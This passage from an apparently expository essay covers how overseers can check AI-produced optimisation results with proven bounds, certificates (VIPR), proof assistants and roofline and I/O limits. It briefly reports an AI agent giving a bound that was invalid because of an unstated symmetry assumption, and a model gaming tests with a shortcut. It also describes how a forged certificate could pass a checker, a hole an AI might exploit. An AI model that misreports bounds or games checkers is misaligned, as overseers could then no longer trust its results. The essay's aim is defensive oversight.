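The remaining gap is 0.46%, so an overseer can say that no future method, human or AI, will improve the best known solution by more than that. The small gap doesn't show that finding the solution took great skill, because even fairly simple solutions to this problem come close to the optimum. Haugland's list of record step functions in *The minimum overlap problem* includes one with only 15 steps, whose value of 0.381531 is within 0.64% of the bound.

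Kim and Pilanci's other problem has a much wider gap. Suppose we draw two numbers independently from the same probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2. Their sum lies in an interval of length 1, so its probability density must reach at least 1 somewhere. The problem is to find how low the peak of that density can be. The best known distribution, from Liu and colleagues, gives the sum a peak density of 1.502745. The agents raised the lower bound from 1.28 to 1.2937, which leaves a gap of 16.2%.

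During this work, the coding agent reported a bound of 1.344, which would have reduced the gap to 11.8%. The proof was valid only for symmetrical distributions because the relaxation had left out asymmetrical ones, any of which might have had a lower peak. The theory agent noticed the mistake and told the coding agent to drop the symmetry assumption. An overseer who had accepted 1.344 would have had false confidence in the solution, even though every step of the proof was correct for symmetrical distributions.

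### A wide gap: kissing spheres in eleven dimensions

The *kissing number* is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, the number of coins that fit around an identical coin, and in three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a thirteenth sphere would fit, and the proof that it doesn't came more than two centuries later.

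A simple bound shows why the problem is hard. In the plane, each coin touching a central coin takes up 60 of the 360 degrees around it, so at most six fit, and six can be placed. In three dimensions, each sphere touching a central sphere fills a round patch of the view from the centre, extending 30 degrees from the patch's midpoint. Each patch covers about 6.7% of the view, so at most 14 fit. The optimum is 12, and the bound is 2 too high because round patches can't cover a sphere without leaving gaps.

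In the eleven-dimensional kissing number problem, a solution is a list of directions, one for each sphere touching a central sphere, with at least 60 degrees between any two. A computer can check a list quickly, but finding a longer one is much harder. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University set the first new records in 20 years, in three different dimensions, including 592 spheres in dimension 11. AlphaEvolve then found 593. AI agents on EinsteinArena, a platform where they can inspect and build on one another's solutions, reached 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still gives 604 as the record in September 2026.

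The best upper bound, 868, predates AlphaEvolve's discovery of 593 spheres, and *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) still used it in October 2026. The gap between 604 and 868 is 264 spheres, or 30.4% of the bound. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), most recent improvements in such bounds come from the three-point bound, a semidefinite relaxation that places conditions on groups of three points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* states that its researchers had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds, so the system worked only on solutions.

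Together, the newer records and the bounds limit the shortfall of AlphaEvolve's original solutions from both sides:

| AlphaEvolve's solution | Shortfall at least | Shortfall at most |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap, 0.380924 | 0.000062 (0.016% of the bound) | 0.001804 (0.48%) |
| 32 circles, 2.93794 | 0.00163 (0.05%) | 0.2536 (7.9%) |
| Kissing spheres in dimension 11, 593 | 11 spheres (1.3%) | 275 spheres (31.7%) |

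For minimum overlap, an overseer can say that AlphaEvolve came within half a percent of the optimum. For kissing spheres in dimension 11, the overseer can say only that the solution was at least 11 spheres short of the optimum. That optimum could be anywhere from 604 to 868, so it would be wrong to report either that AI has "nearly solved" the problem or that 264 spheres are missing.

Expert opinion isn't a reliable substitute for a bound here. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* reports that mathematicians widely believed an earlier table of record constructions contained the true values, until new constructions beat some of them. In dimensions 8 and 24, by contrast, the bounds equal the best constructions, with 240 and 196,560 spheres. An AI system that returned 240 directions in dimension 8 would match the bound, so no further search would be needed.

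### When AI proves a limit as well as finding a solution

Yang and colleagues' Qiushi Engine, a team of AI agents developed at Zhejiang University, set kissing-number records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. It also proved that some of its constructions are the largest possible of their type, but these proofs cover only restricted versions of the problem.

One of these proofs concerns a common way to build large arrangements. Mathematicians start with a good arrangement in fewer dimensions and replace some of its directions with several copies, each tilted into the new dimensions. If every copy extends a distance h into the new dimensions, and h² is less than 1/2, the number of copies of one direction is at most

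1/(1 − 2h²), rounded down

and also at most one more than the number of new dimensions. With h² = 1/3 and two new dimensions, both limits are 3. Three copies do fit, if their tilts point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The solution therefore reaches the bound, and no better way to copy a single direction at that height exists.

This settles one step in one kind of construction and places no limit on the kissing number itself. The same study shows why the difference matters. In dimension 25, the record arrangement of 197,579 spheres appeared to be full, but Qiushi Engine made room for one more by moving a whole layer of 552 points without changing their positions relative to one another.

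AI systems can also prove limits for methods that people devised, as OpenAI's model did for Goemans and Williamson's Max-Cut algorithm.

### Packing rules and what their excess contains

Researchers scored AI-written programs against bounds before AlphaEvolve. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary search selects among them. One of its tasks was *bin packing*, fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. FunSearch evolved rules for choosing a bin for each item as it arrives, and its developers scored each rule by its excess, the number of bins it used beyond a lower bound on the number needed.

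The excess depends heavily on the choice of bound. Suppose ten items each fill 60% of a bin. Their total size is six bins, so no packing can use fewer than six. But no two items fit together, so every packing needs ten, and even a perfect rule has an excess of 67% over the bound of six. A better bound counts the items that fill more than half a bin, since each needs its own bin. This bound is ten, so the same rule has an excess of zero.

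A rule that must place each item before seeing the next has another disadvantage. Suppose each bin holds 10 kilograms and two 4-kilogram items arrive. If nothing else follows, the best choice is to put both in one bin. If two 6-kilogram items follow, the best choice is to put the first two in separate bins and add a 6-kilogram item to each. That takes two bins, whereas putting the first two items together means using three. No rule can make the best choice in both cases, because the cases look identical when the second item arrives.

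The lower bound assumes that the packer knows all the items in advance, so the extra bins a rule uses beyond that bound include some that no rule could have saved without knowing the later items. An overseer who wants to know how much better the rule could be needs a bound for rules that also lack this knowledge. The usual lower bounds for bin packing don't provide one.

### Neural networks that predict a bound

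In the cases so far, someone had to prove a bound or solve a relaxation for each problem. Some companies, such as power grid operators that replan after every change in demand, solve thousands of similar problems a day. A neural network can learn to predict a good solution almost instantly, but the operator then doesn't know how close it is to the optimum. Mathieu Tanneau and Pascal Van Hentenryck's Dual Lagrangian Learning addresses this by training a network to predict the dual solution, the set of values that proves a bound.

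A network's raw prediction usually proves nothing. In the knapsack problem from the previous section, each item's charge plus its surplus must at least equal its value. Suppose a network predicts a price of 3.50 euros per kilogram and surpluses of 15, 20 and 5 euros for items A, B and C. Adding these up as if they were valid gives

50 × 3.50 + 15 + 20 + 5 = 215

This can't be a bound, because items B and C are worth 220 euros together and fit in the bag. The error is that the predicted figures don't cover the items' values. Item A, for instance, is worth 60 euros, but its charge and surplus add up to only 35 + 15 = 50 euros.

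The repair keeps the predicted price, or replaces it with zero if it is negative, and recalculates the surpluses from it:

50 × 3.50 + (60 − 35) + (100 − 70) + (120 − 105) = 245

This bound is valid because any price that isn't negative gives one. In the notation used for weak duality, with at most uj units of each quantity available, the general formula is

bound = Σi yi bi + Σj uj × max(0, cj − Σi yi aij)

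The calculation takes only multiplications and additions, so it is about as fast as the prediction itself.

Developers can also use the formula to train the network, without knowing the optimum of any training problem. They calculate the repaired bound for each prediction and adjust the network to lower that bound. The repaired bound can never fall below the true optimum, so training can't reward invalid bounds. The same principle applies to semidefinite relaxations, but the repair is more complicated because it must make a whole matrix positive semidefinite.

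Another repair keeps the predicted figures and adds an allowance for their errors. In the example, the figures for A, B and C are each 10 euros below the items' values. The bag holds at most one of each, so the allowance is 30 euros, and adding it to 215 also gives 245. Kim and Pilanci made a similar correction to the output of their solver, which satisfied the dual rules only approximately. They calculated how large the violations and rounding errors could be and subtracted their greatest possible effect from the lower bound.

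Suppose a second network chooses the packing with items A and C, worth 180 euros. The gap is then 245 − 180 = 65 euros, which has three causes:

65 = 40 (a better packing exists) + 20 (the relaxation allows fractions) + 5 (the predicted price is not the best one)

More training could remove the last 5 euros but not the 20, because no price per kilogram gives a bound below 240. The operator sees only the total of 65, but can use it to decide which problems need more attention. A prediction with a gap of 0.5% may be good enough to use at once, but if the gap is 20%, the operator can send the problem to an ordinary solver, which may find a better solution, a better bound or both.

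## Checking a bound without trusting whoever produced it

The grid operator in the last example can rely on the repaired bound because anyone can repeat the short calculation behind it. Most bounds come from an hours-long solver run, a long proof or an AI-written program, and an error in any of these can make the bound false.

A false bound is more dangerous than a false solution because it is harder to detect. Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs 600 euros a day. If an AI system returns a plan for 500 that puts twice the permitted load in one van, the manager will find the overload by checking the plan against the rules. Suppose the system instead returns a workable plan for 1,000 and falsely claims that no plan can cost less than 990. The plan satisfies every rule and costs only about 1% more than the claimed bound, so it looks almost optimal even though it wastes 400 euros a day. The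 manager could expose the false claim only by finding a cheaper plan or a mistake in the argument for 990, and has little reason to look for either.

Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik, who tested solvers on AlphaEvolve's problems, give a similar warning in *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (INFORMS's *OR/MS Today*, 2026). When a language model writes a search program, anyone can test the solutions it finds. When the model writes the formulas that describe the problem, or its own program for calculating bounds, claims about the bound are "difficult to verify externally" without studying those formulas or that code. They mention a repeat of the AlphaEvolve study in which the language model wrote such formulas and passed them to a solver. They give no example of a false bound, but the AI agent's figure of 1.344 was one. A later section covers the limits that language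 models derive on the speed of GPU programs.

### An answer with a witness

A *certifying algorithm* returns a *witness*, or certificate, with each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes the witness as an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised that particular answer. A separate program, the checker, reads the problem, the answer and the witness, and accepts or rejects them.

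The idea is old. Mehlhorn, in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, traces it back to methods such as Euclid's for finding the largest number that divides two others. Suppose a program reports that 12 is the largest number that divides both 84 and 60. Two divisions confirm that 12 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the program supplies 3 and −4 as a witness:

3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12

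Dividing 84 and 60 by 12 leaves no remainder, so the proposed solution, 12, is a common divisor. The witness 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12 proves that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 12.

Mehlhorn notes that a developer can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. This is useful for AI systems, because nobody can prove a language model correct by inspecting its parameters. If the model supplies a witness with its bound, the overseer needs to trust only the checker.

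The alternative would be to prove that the solver never makes a mistake. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls this unrealistic because the methods are so complex and the programs so long, and recommends a certificate for each solved problem instead. According to Cheung and colleagues, a modern solver easily has several hundred thousand lines of code. They add that the best many users can do is run several solvers and compare the results, but solvers that share an error would still give matching results.

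### Why whole numbers need a longer certificate

For a linear program, the witness is a list of multipliers, one for each rule, like the price and surpluses that proved the knapsack's bound of 240. Checking them takes about one multiplication and one addition per number in the problem, no matter how long the solver took to find them.

When quantities must be whole numbers, a proof of the bound usually has to cover every branch of the solver's search, of which there may be millions. Solvers also use many techniques to shorten the search, and a checker that could verify all of them would itself be very complicated.

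Cheung and colleagues therefore designed *VIPR* (short for "Verifying Integer Programming Results"), a format that turns the whole search into a list of statements. Each statement must follow from the problem's rules and earlier statements in one of a few simple ways:

- An *assumption* opens a branch, for example by supposing that y is at most 0. The checker keeps track of every later statement that depends on it.
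- A *linear combination* multiplies rules or earlier statements by chosen numbers and adds them up.
- *Rounding* raises a lower limit to the next whole number when the quantity it applies to must be whole.
- *Unsplitting* closes two branches. If a statement holds when y is at most 0 and also when y is at least 1, it holds for every whole number y, and the checker removes both assumptions.

In *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, Szeider (2026) works through a complete certificate for a problem with two yes-or-no decisions, which we can think of as whether a company hires each of two vans. The first van carries 3 tonnes and costs 200 euros, the second carries 2 tonnes and costs 300 euros, and the company has 4 tonnes to deliver. Let x be 1 if the company hires the first van and 0 if not, and define y the same way for the second. The cost in hundreds of euros is 2x +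 3y, and the company's choice must satisfy 3x + 2y ≥ 4.

Neither van is large enough alone, so the company must hire both for 500 euros. The certificate proves this in eight steps that a computer can check:

| Step | Statement | Reason | Depends on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 3y ≥ 7/2 | 3/2 × (3x + 2y ≥ 4) − 5/2 × (x ≤ 1) | none |
| 2 | 2x + 3y ≥ 4 | round up step 1 | none |
| 3 | y ≤ 0 | assumption | 3 |
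| 4 | 0 ≤ −1/2 | 3/2 × (x ≤ 1) − 1/2 × (3x + 2y ≥ 4) + step 3 | 3 |
| 5 | y ≥ 1 | assumption | 5 |
| 6 | 2x + 3y ≥ 13/3 | 2/3 × (3x + 2y ≥ 4) + 5/3 × step 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2x + 3y ≥ 5 | round up step 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 2x + 3y ≥ 5 | unsplit steps 4 and 7 | none |

Multiplying x ≤ 1 by −5/2 gives −5/2 x ≥ −5/2, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Step 4 is impossible, so every feasible plan uses the second van. Step 7 shows that every plan with the second van costs at least 5. Step 8 combines the two cases.

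The checker repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions, then confirms that the last statement depends on no assumption and is at least as strong as the claimed bound. The certificate also contains the solution x = 1, y = 1, which has an objective value of 5, so 5 is the optimum. Steps 1 and 2 record the bound before the split and could be deleted, since no later step uses them.

### How large certificates get

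Cheung and colleagues tested VIPR on 107 problems with a version of the open-source solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic. They allowed an hour per problem and 10 gigabytes per certificate. The solver finished 52 problems both with and without writing a certificate. The table gives averages (a form of geometric mean) over these 52, with certificate sizes measured after unnecessary steps were removed.

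| Problems | Solving only | Solving and writing certificate | Checking | Certificate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 numerically easy | 23.2 s | 48.0 s | 11.5 s | 34 MB |
| 13 numerically difficult | 22.9 s | 40.7 s | 5.3 s | 15 MB |

Checking took much less time than solving. Of the other 55 problems, 17 reached the size limit and 38 ran out of time. In the most extreme case, removing unnecessary steps shrank a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. In that case, the solver had the final bound before its first split and spent the rest of the run looking for an optimal solution, which needs no proof beyond the solution itself.

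A better description of the problem can also shorten the proof. *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements* (Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj, 2018) used SCIP and VIPR to settle one case of an open question about families of sets. With the first set of formulas, the certificate was 21 gigabytes and took 21 minutes to check. Adding rules based on known theorems cut the certificate to 163 megabytes and the checking time to 29 seconds.

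Researchers can build a checker for a single important problem. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a travelling salesman problem that arose in chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The Concorde program solved it in 2005 and 2006, and the shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a program and data that together certify that no tour is shorter, so anyone who doubts Concorde can check the result without repeating the search.

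### Rounding errors and the price of exactness

The VIPR checker uses exact fractions because ordinary solvers round their numbers, which can make a bound wrong. Computers normally store about 16 digits of a number, and they can't store 0.1 or 0.2 exactly in binary. With this rounding, 10 × (0.1 + 0.2) comes to 3.0000000000000004. If that is the lower bound on a cost that must be a whole number, the solver would round it up to 4 and discard a branch that contains a valid plan costing 3.

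Solvers ignore very small differences to avoid such mistakes, but errors can build up over millions of calculations. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) state in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that solvers using this arithmetic can't guarantee that their results are unaffected by rounding errors. Wrong results are rare, according to Cheung and colleagues, but solvers have produced some when engineers used them to verify circuit designs.

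SCIP 10.0 has an exact mode for problems with linear rules. It still uses fast, approximate arithmetic for much of its work, but always rounds in the direction that weakens the bound. For example, it may replace a lower bound of 13/3 with 4.33 but never with 4.34. It switches to exact fractions where this isn't enough. Since long fractions slow the solver, Eifler and Gleixner limited the denominators in its cutting planes to 131,072 and corrected each plane for the difference. In their tests, this raised the number of problems solved within two hours from 136 to 145.

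Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard set of problems, with three runs per problem and two hours per run. Ordinary SCIP finished 342 runs and the exact mode finished 161. They estimate that exact solving currently takes around ten times as long as ordinary SCIP, but only three to four times as long when ordinary SCIP is limited to the same techniques. The rest of the slowdown comes from techniques that have no exact version yet.

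The VIPR certificate also doesn't cover the simplifications SCIP makes before the search, such as removing redundant rules. A bug in this stage could therefore produce a false bound for the original problem, even though the certificate is valid for the simplified one. Researchers can certify this stage separately, but only for problems with only yes-or-no decisions and whole-number data.

Szeider developed a way to get certificates without an exact solver. The program, called Vorc, asks the commercial solver Gurobi for approximate multipliers and repairs them. In step 6 of the van certificate, suppose Gurobi returns 0.67 and 1.66 instead of 2/3 and 5/3. The combination is then

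2.01x + 3y ≥ 4.34

The left-hand side exceeds the cost, 2x + 3y, by 0.01x. Since x is at most 1, the excess is at most 0.01, so the cost is at least 4.33. This bound is slightly weaker than 13/3, but it is proved exactly and still rounds up to 5. If the first attempt fails, Vorc tries again with more precise fractions. Errors by Gurobi can make the certificate longer or prevent Vorc from finding one, but they can't make a false bound pass the check.

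Szeider ran Vorc and SCIP's exact mode on the 223 benchmark problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, allowing an hour for each problem. Vorc produced certificates for 21 problems and SCIP for 33. Only seven problems were certified by both, so together the tools certified 47, or 21%. An overseer who insists on a certificate will therefore often have to wait more than an hour or accept a weaker certified bound. On 69 smaller problems that Szeider generated and both tools solved, Vorc's certificates were on average 14.4 times smaller than SCIP's.

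### Checking the checker

Even a small checker can have errors. Wood, Zhou and colleagues forged a certificate that the original VIPR checker accepted (*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, 2023). The certificate claimed that the maximum of x + y, with x and y each 0 or 1, is 1, when it is actually 2.

The forgery misused another VIPR rule, which lets a certificate draw conclusions from a known solution. The solution x = 0, y = 1 has a value of 1, so the optimum is at least 1. The forged certificate cited this solution as proof that the optimum is *at most* 1, and the checker accepted it. The format's original specification hadn't stated exactly when this rule applies.

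Wood and colleagues consider it unlikely that an established solver would write such a certificate. But an AI system rewarded during training for certificates that pass could find a hole like this by trial and error, much as GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut passed KernelBench's tests.

To close such holes, Wood and colleagues turned the VIPR rules into a logical formula and used a computer to help prove that the formula is true exactly when a certificate is valid. A separate logic program then evaluates the formula for each certificate. It confirmed all 106 certificates from the original VIPR experiments but took two to four times as long as the old checker on average, even though it ran on several machines. The proof covers the formula but not the roughly 4,500 lines of code that translate certificates into it. Hojny and colleagues mention another VIPR checker whose developers have formally verified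 its code.

### Proof assistants and the statement a person must read

VIPR handles only problems with linear rules. A *proof assistant* can check almost any mathematical argument, including the area bound for circles and the averages behind the minimum overlap bound. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, users write definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step. An AI system can write the proof, and nobody has to read it, however long it is.

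Researchers already use proof assistants to check bounds. Kepler's conjecture is a bound on density, stating that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Wood and colleagues note that its proof requires thousands of linear programs to have no solution, which researchers verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also suggest that Lean could check VIPR certificates using their formula.

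Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions and the basic axioms. A person still has to read the theorem and the definitions to find out what the system has proved. A bound for the delivery company might read:

For every plan p, if p obeys the rules, then the cost of p is at least 950.

The manager, or someone the manager trusts, must check what "plan", "obeys the rules" and "cost" mean in the formal text. If the definition of cost counts each van's daily fee twice, the theorem can be true and still give the wrong bound for real plans. If two of the rules contradict each other, no plan obeys them all, and Lean will accept a proof that every plan obeying them costs at least a million euros. Whoever checks the definitions should also use Lean to list the axioms behind the proof, in case the AI system has added one or left a step unproved.

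A simple safeguard is to require a second proof that the AI's plan satisfies the same formal rules and costs 1,000 euros. This rules out contradictory rules, since at least one plan then satisfies them all. It doesn't rule out an unnecessary rule that the AI's plan happens to satisfy.

For the question about families of sets, Eifler and colleagues checked the problem statement as well as the proof. They point out that a VIPR certificate is valid only for the problem written at the top of its own file, and a programming error could have made that problem differ from the intended one. They therefore used the proof assistant Coq to write a program that builds the intended problem independently and compares it with the one in the file. The comparison took less than five seconds. They could do this because the question has an exact mathematical definition. A company's delivery problem usually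 has no such definition and exists only in contracts, work schedules and its staff's knowledge.

### A perfect certificate for the wrong problem

Suppose a company must deliver two orders of 60 parcels each to the north of a city and two orders of 40 parcels each to the south. A van holds 100 parcels and costs 300 euros a day. An AI system studies past plans, finds that every van stayed in one district, and adds a rule that vans must do so.

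Under that rule, the north needs at least 120/100 = 1.2 vans, which rounds up to 2, and the south needs at least 0.8, which rounds up to 1. Every plan therefore needs three vans and costs at least 900 euros. The AI system returns a plan for 900 euros with a certificate that any checker will accept, and the gap is zero.

But the vans stayed in one district only because the company used to have two depots. Without that rule, each van can carry an order of 60 and an order of 40, so two vans are enough, at a cost of 600 euros a day. The proof has no mistake, but the company pays 300 euros a day too much. The false bound of 1.344 also came from an assumption that was not part of the real problem, in that case symmetry.

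Leaving out a real rule is easier to detect. If the AI system omits the limit on drivers' hours, it has solved a relaxation, so its bound is still valid for the real problem. Its plan may require a driver to work 14 hours, but the manager will notice this when checking the plan. An unnecessary rule can make the bound false while the plan still passes every check. A wrong number can have the same effect. If someone enters a van's capacity as 90 parcels instead of 100, the bound is three vans even without the district rule.

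An overseer can look for unnecessary rules by testing the formulas on plans the company knows it can carry out, such as old plans or suggestions from drivers. If the formulas rule out a workable plan, they are too strict. If a workable plan costs less than the bound, the bound is false for the real problem, even if the certificate proves it for the formal one.

The overseer can also drop the rules one at a time and recalculate the bound each time. Without the district rule, the bound falls from 900 to 600 euros, so the manager should ask who requires that rule. Answering takes knowledge of the business but no mathematics. Until someone can give a reason for the rule, the company should compare the AI's plan with the 600-euro bound.

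## How hardware limits bound the speed of a program

When an AI system writes a kernel, the optimum is the shortest run time of any correct program for the job. Nobody can list all such programs, but every one has to do the arithmetic and move the data, and the chip does both at limited rates. Those rates give a lower bound on the run time, much as the area of a square gave an upper bound for the circles packed into it.

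### The roofline model

Suppose a chip can do at most 1,000 trillion operations (additions or multiplications) per second and can move at most 4 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. The second figure is its *memory bandwidth*. Dividing a program's operations by the first rate gives a minimum time for the arithmetic, and dividing its bytes by the second gives a minimum time for the memory traffic. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so adding the two times would not give a valid bound. But the program can't finish before the slower job is done:

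run time ≥ max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

This is the *roofline model*, which *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed for comparing programs and processors. Each of the two times is the optimum of a relaxation that ignores the other limit.

When a program multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, which takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The program also has to read both matrices and write the result, with each number stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

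arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ = 137 billion operations, or 0.137 milliseconds

memory: 3 × 4,096² × 2 = 101 million bytes, or 0.025 milliseconds

The bound is therefore 0.137 ms. If an AI system's kernel takes 0.20 ms, it can be sped up by a factor of at most 0.20/0.137, or 1.46.

Adding the same two matrices takes only 17 million operations, or 0.00002 ms of arithmetic, but the program still has to move 101 million bytes. The bound is therefore 0.025 ms, and a kernel that took 0.20 ms would take about eight times as long as the bound.

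The *arithmetic intensity* of a program is the number of operations it does per byte moved. It is 1,365 for the multiplication and 1/6 for the addition. Williams and colleagues call it "operational intensity", partly because they count only traffic that reaches main memory, after the chip's caches (small, fast on-chip memories) have absorbed the rest. In terms of intensity, the model becomes

operations per second ≤ min(peak arithmetic rate, bandwidth × intensity)

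On a graph, this limit rises with intensity and then becomes flat, like a roof. The corner is the *ridge point*, here 1,000 trillion / 4 trillion = 250 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits programs above the ridge point, and memory limits those below it. At its bound, the matrix addition does 0.67 trillion operations per second, less than 0.1% of the chip's peak. No kernel could do better, but an overseer who saw only that percentage might think this one was terrible. Faster arithmetic circuits wouldn't help, and *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) concludes that the answer is no.

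Williams and colleagues tested the model with four scientific kernels on four computers. All 16 combinations stayed below the roof, even after extensive tuning. The computers' ridge points ranged from 0.33 to 6.7 operations per byte. Newer chips have much higher ridge points because arithmetic has sped up more than memory has. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), the ridge point of Nvidia's H100 is 20 with its ordinary circuits, 147 with its Tensor Cores, and 590 with its Tensor Cores working on 8-bit numbers.

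### When the chip can't hold all the data

The 0.025 ms figure for the matrix multiplication assumes that the program fetches each number once. But each number in an input matrix is used in 4,096 multiplications, and if the chip has no room to keep it, the program has to fetch it again. A program that fetched two numbers for every multiplication would move about 275 billion bytes, which would take 69 ms, or 500 times the bound.

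Programmers avoid most of this traffic by working in blocks. Suppose the chip keeps a block of 256 × 256 results and fetches 256 numbers at a time from each input matrix. These 512 numbers are enough for 65,536 multiplications. The result has 16 rows and 16 columns of such blocks, so the program fetches each input matrix 16 times and writes the result once. It moves the equivalent of 33 matrices instead of 3, which takes 0.277 ms. With blocks of 512 × 512, it moves 17 matrices in 0.143 ms but needs four times as much on-chip storage.

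To show that no cleverer arrangement can avoid the extra traffic, we need a bound that takes storage into account. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, laid the groundwork with the *red-blue pebble game*. The board is a network of points, one for each input and each result of an operation. A red pebble on a point means that the number is in fast on-chip storage, and a blue pebble means that it is in main memory. The player may have any number of blue pebbles but only S red ones on the board, and has four moves:

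- *Fetch*: put a red pebble on a point that has a blue one.
- *Store*: put a blue pebble on a point that has a red one.
- *Compute*: put a red pebble on a result if all the numbers it depends on have red pebbles.
- *Delete*: remove any pebble.

The game starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and ends with blue pebbles on the outputs. The goal is to use as few fetches and stores as possible.

Calculating a × b + c × d shows how the number of red pebbles affects data movement. With four, the player fetches a and b, computes their product, and deletes a and b. The player then fetches c and d, computes their product, and adds the two products. This takes four fetches and one store. With three, computing c × d uses every red pebble, so the player must first store a × b and later fetch it again, which brings the total to seven transfers. The simple roofline count is five in both cases because it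 includes each input and output only once.

Hong and Kung proved that the ordinary method of multiplying two n × n matrices needs a number of fetches and stores at least proportional to n³/√S, where S is the storage capacity. Quadrupling the storage can therefore halve the traffic at best. However, this result can't be converted into a time in milliseconds without the constant of proportionality. *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019) calls such constants critical for use in a roofline.

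Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found the exact constant for the leading term. Their proof has three steps:

1. Divide any program's run into stretches with 2S fetches each. During one stretch, the program can use at most 3S different numbers, namely the S already on the chip and the 2S it fetches.
2. Picture each multiplication as a small cube in a large box, with its position showing which numbers it combines and which result it contributes to. The numbers that a group of cubes uses from the three matrices are the group's shadows on three walls of the box. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, the number of cubes is at most the square root of the product of the three shadow areas. With 3S numbers in total, this is largest when each shadow has area S, so one stretch contains at most √(S × S × S) = S√S multiplications.
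3. The whole calculation has n³ multiplications and therefore needs at least n³/(S√S) stretches. Since every stretch except perhaps the last has 2S fetches, the program makes at least 2n³/√S − 2S of them.

This version of the proof covers programs that add the product to an existing matrix. For a plain multiplication, and counting stores as well, Smith and colleagues obtain

numbers moved ≥ 2n³/√S − 3S

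Suppose the imagined chip has 256 kilobytes of on-chip storage, enough for 131,072 16-bit numbers. The program then has to move at least 379 million numbers, which takes 0.190 ms, so the bound rises from 0.137 to 0.190 ms. The kernel's time of 0.20 ms is now only 1.05 times the bound. At least 0.052 ms of the original 0.063 ms gap existed because the first bound was too low. With a megabyte of storage, the minimum memory time would fall to 0.094 ms and arithmetic would again set the bound.

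The bound's constant factor strongly affects the result. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) describes an earlier bound whose leading term, for a single processor, is about 11 times smaller. That bound would have given 0.017 ms, less than the time needed to move each matrix once. The same paper proves a slightly stronger bound than Smith's, 2n³/√S + n², for a chip that starts with no data. This gives 0.198 ms, so the kernel would be within about 1% of the optimum.

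These results cover only the ordinary method of matrix multiplication. *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) derives a different bound for methods like Strassen's, which use fewer multiplications.

### Finding the least traffic by search

Working out such a proof for every kind of computation would take a long time. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) presents Orojenesis, a tool that finds limits on data movement by search. It models a simplified chip with one processor, one on-chip store of any size and an unlimited main memory. It tries every way of dividing a computation into equal blocks and ordering the steps, and calculates the storage and traffic each requires, as we did for blocks of 256 and 512. The least traffic for each amount of storage forms a curve. For a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the tool checked 90,000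 arrangements in 18 seconds.

The curve falls as storage grows, until the chip can hold roughly the smallest of the matrices. In our example, that takes about 34 megabytes, at which point the simple figure of 0.025 ms becomes attainable. Huang and colleagues compared the curve with the actual memory traffic on four Nvidia GPUs and found that no program moved less data than the curve allows.

They also measured a multiplication of this size on an A100 GPU. It moved 6.5 times as much data as the simple count to and from main memory, and 32.3 times as much between two levels of on-chip memory. These ratios reflect both the program's inefficiency (shortfall) and the chip's limited storage (slack).

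A search proves a limit only for the arrangements it covers. Huang and colleagues consider only blocks that divide the matrices evenly, and they note that uneven blocks could smooth out steps in some of their curves. Suppose the chip has room for 120,000 numbers. Blocks of 256 × 256 fit, but the next larger even division, 512 × 256, doesn't. If each side were instead divided into 12 slightly uneven parts of at most 342, the blocks would still fit and the traffic would fall from 33 matrices to 25, so an overseer who took 33 as the minimum would be wrong.

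A bound for a sequence of operations also has to allow for merging them. Suppose a program adds three matrices in two steps. Run separately, each step moves three matrices and takes at least 0.025 ms, for a total of at least 0.050 ms. A merged program reads the three inputs and writes one result, without sending the intermediate sum to main memory. It moves four matrices instead of six, so the correct bound is 0.034 ms. For one block of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found that merging could cut traffic by up to a factor of 5.6, given 320 megabytes of on-chip storage.

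### What has to be true for the figure to be a bound

The calculation 137 billion operations / 1,000 trillion operations per second is correct, but it gives a lower bound on the run time only if every acceptable program must do at least 137 billion operations and can do them no faster than that rate. As with the delivery company's district rule, the bound can be false if it relies on an unnecessary assumption.

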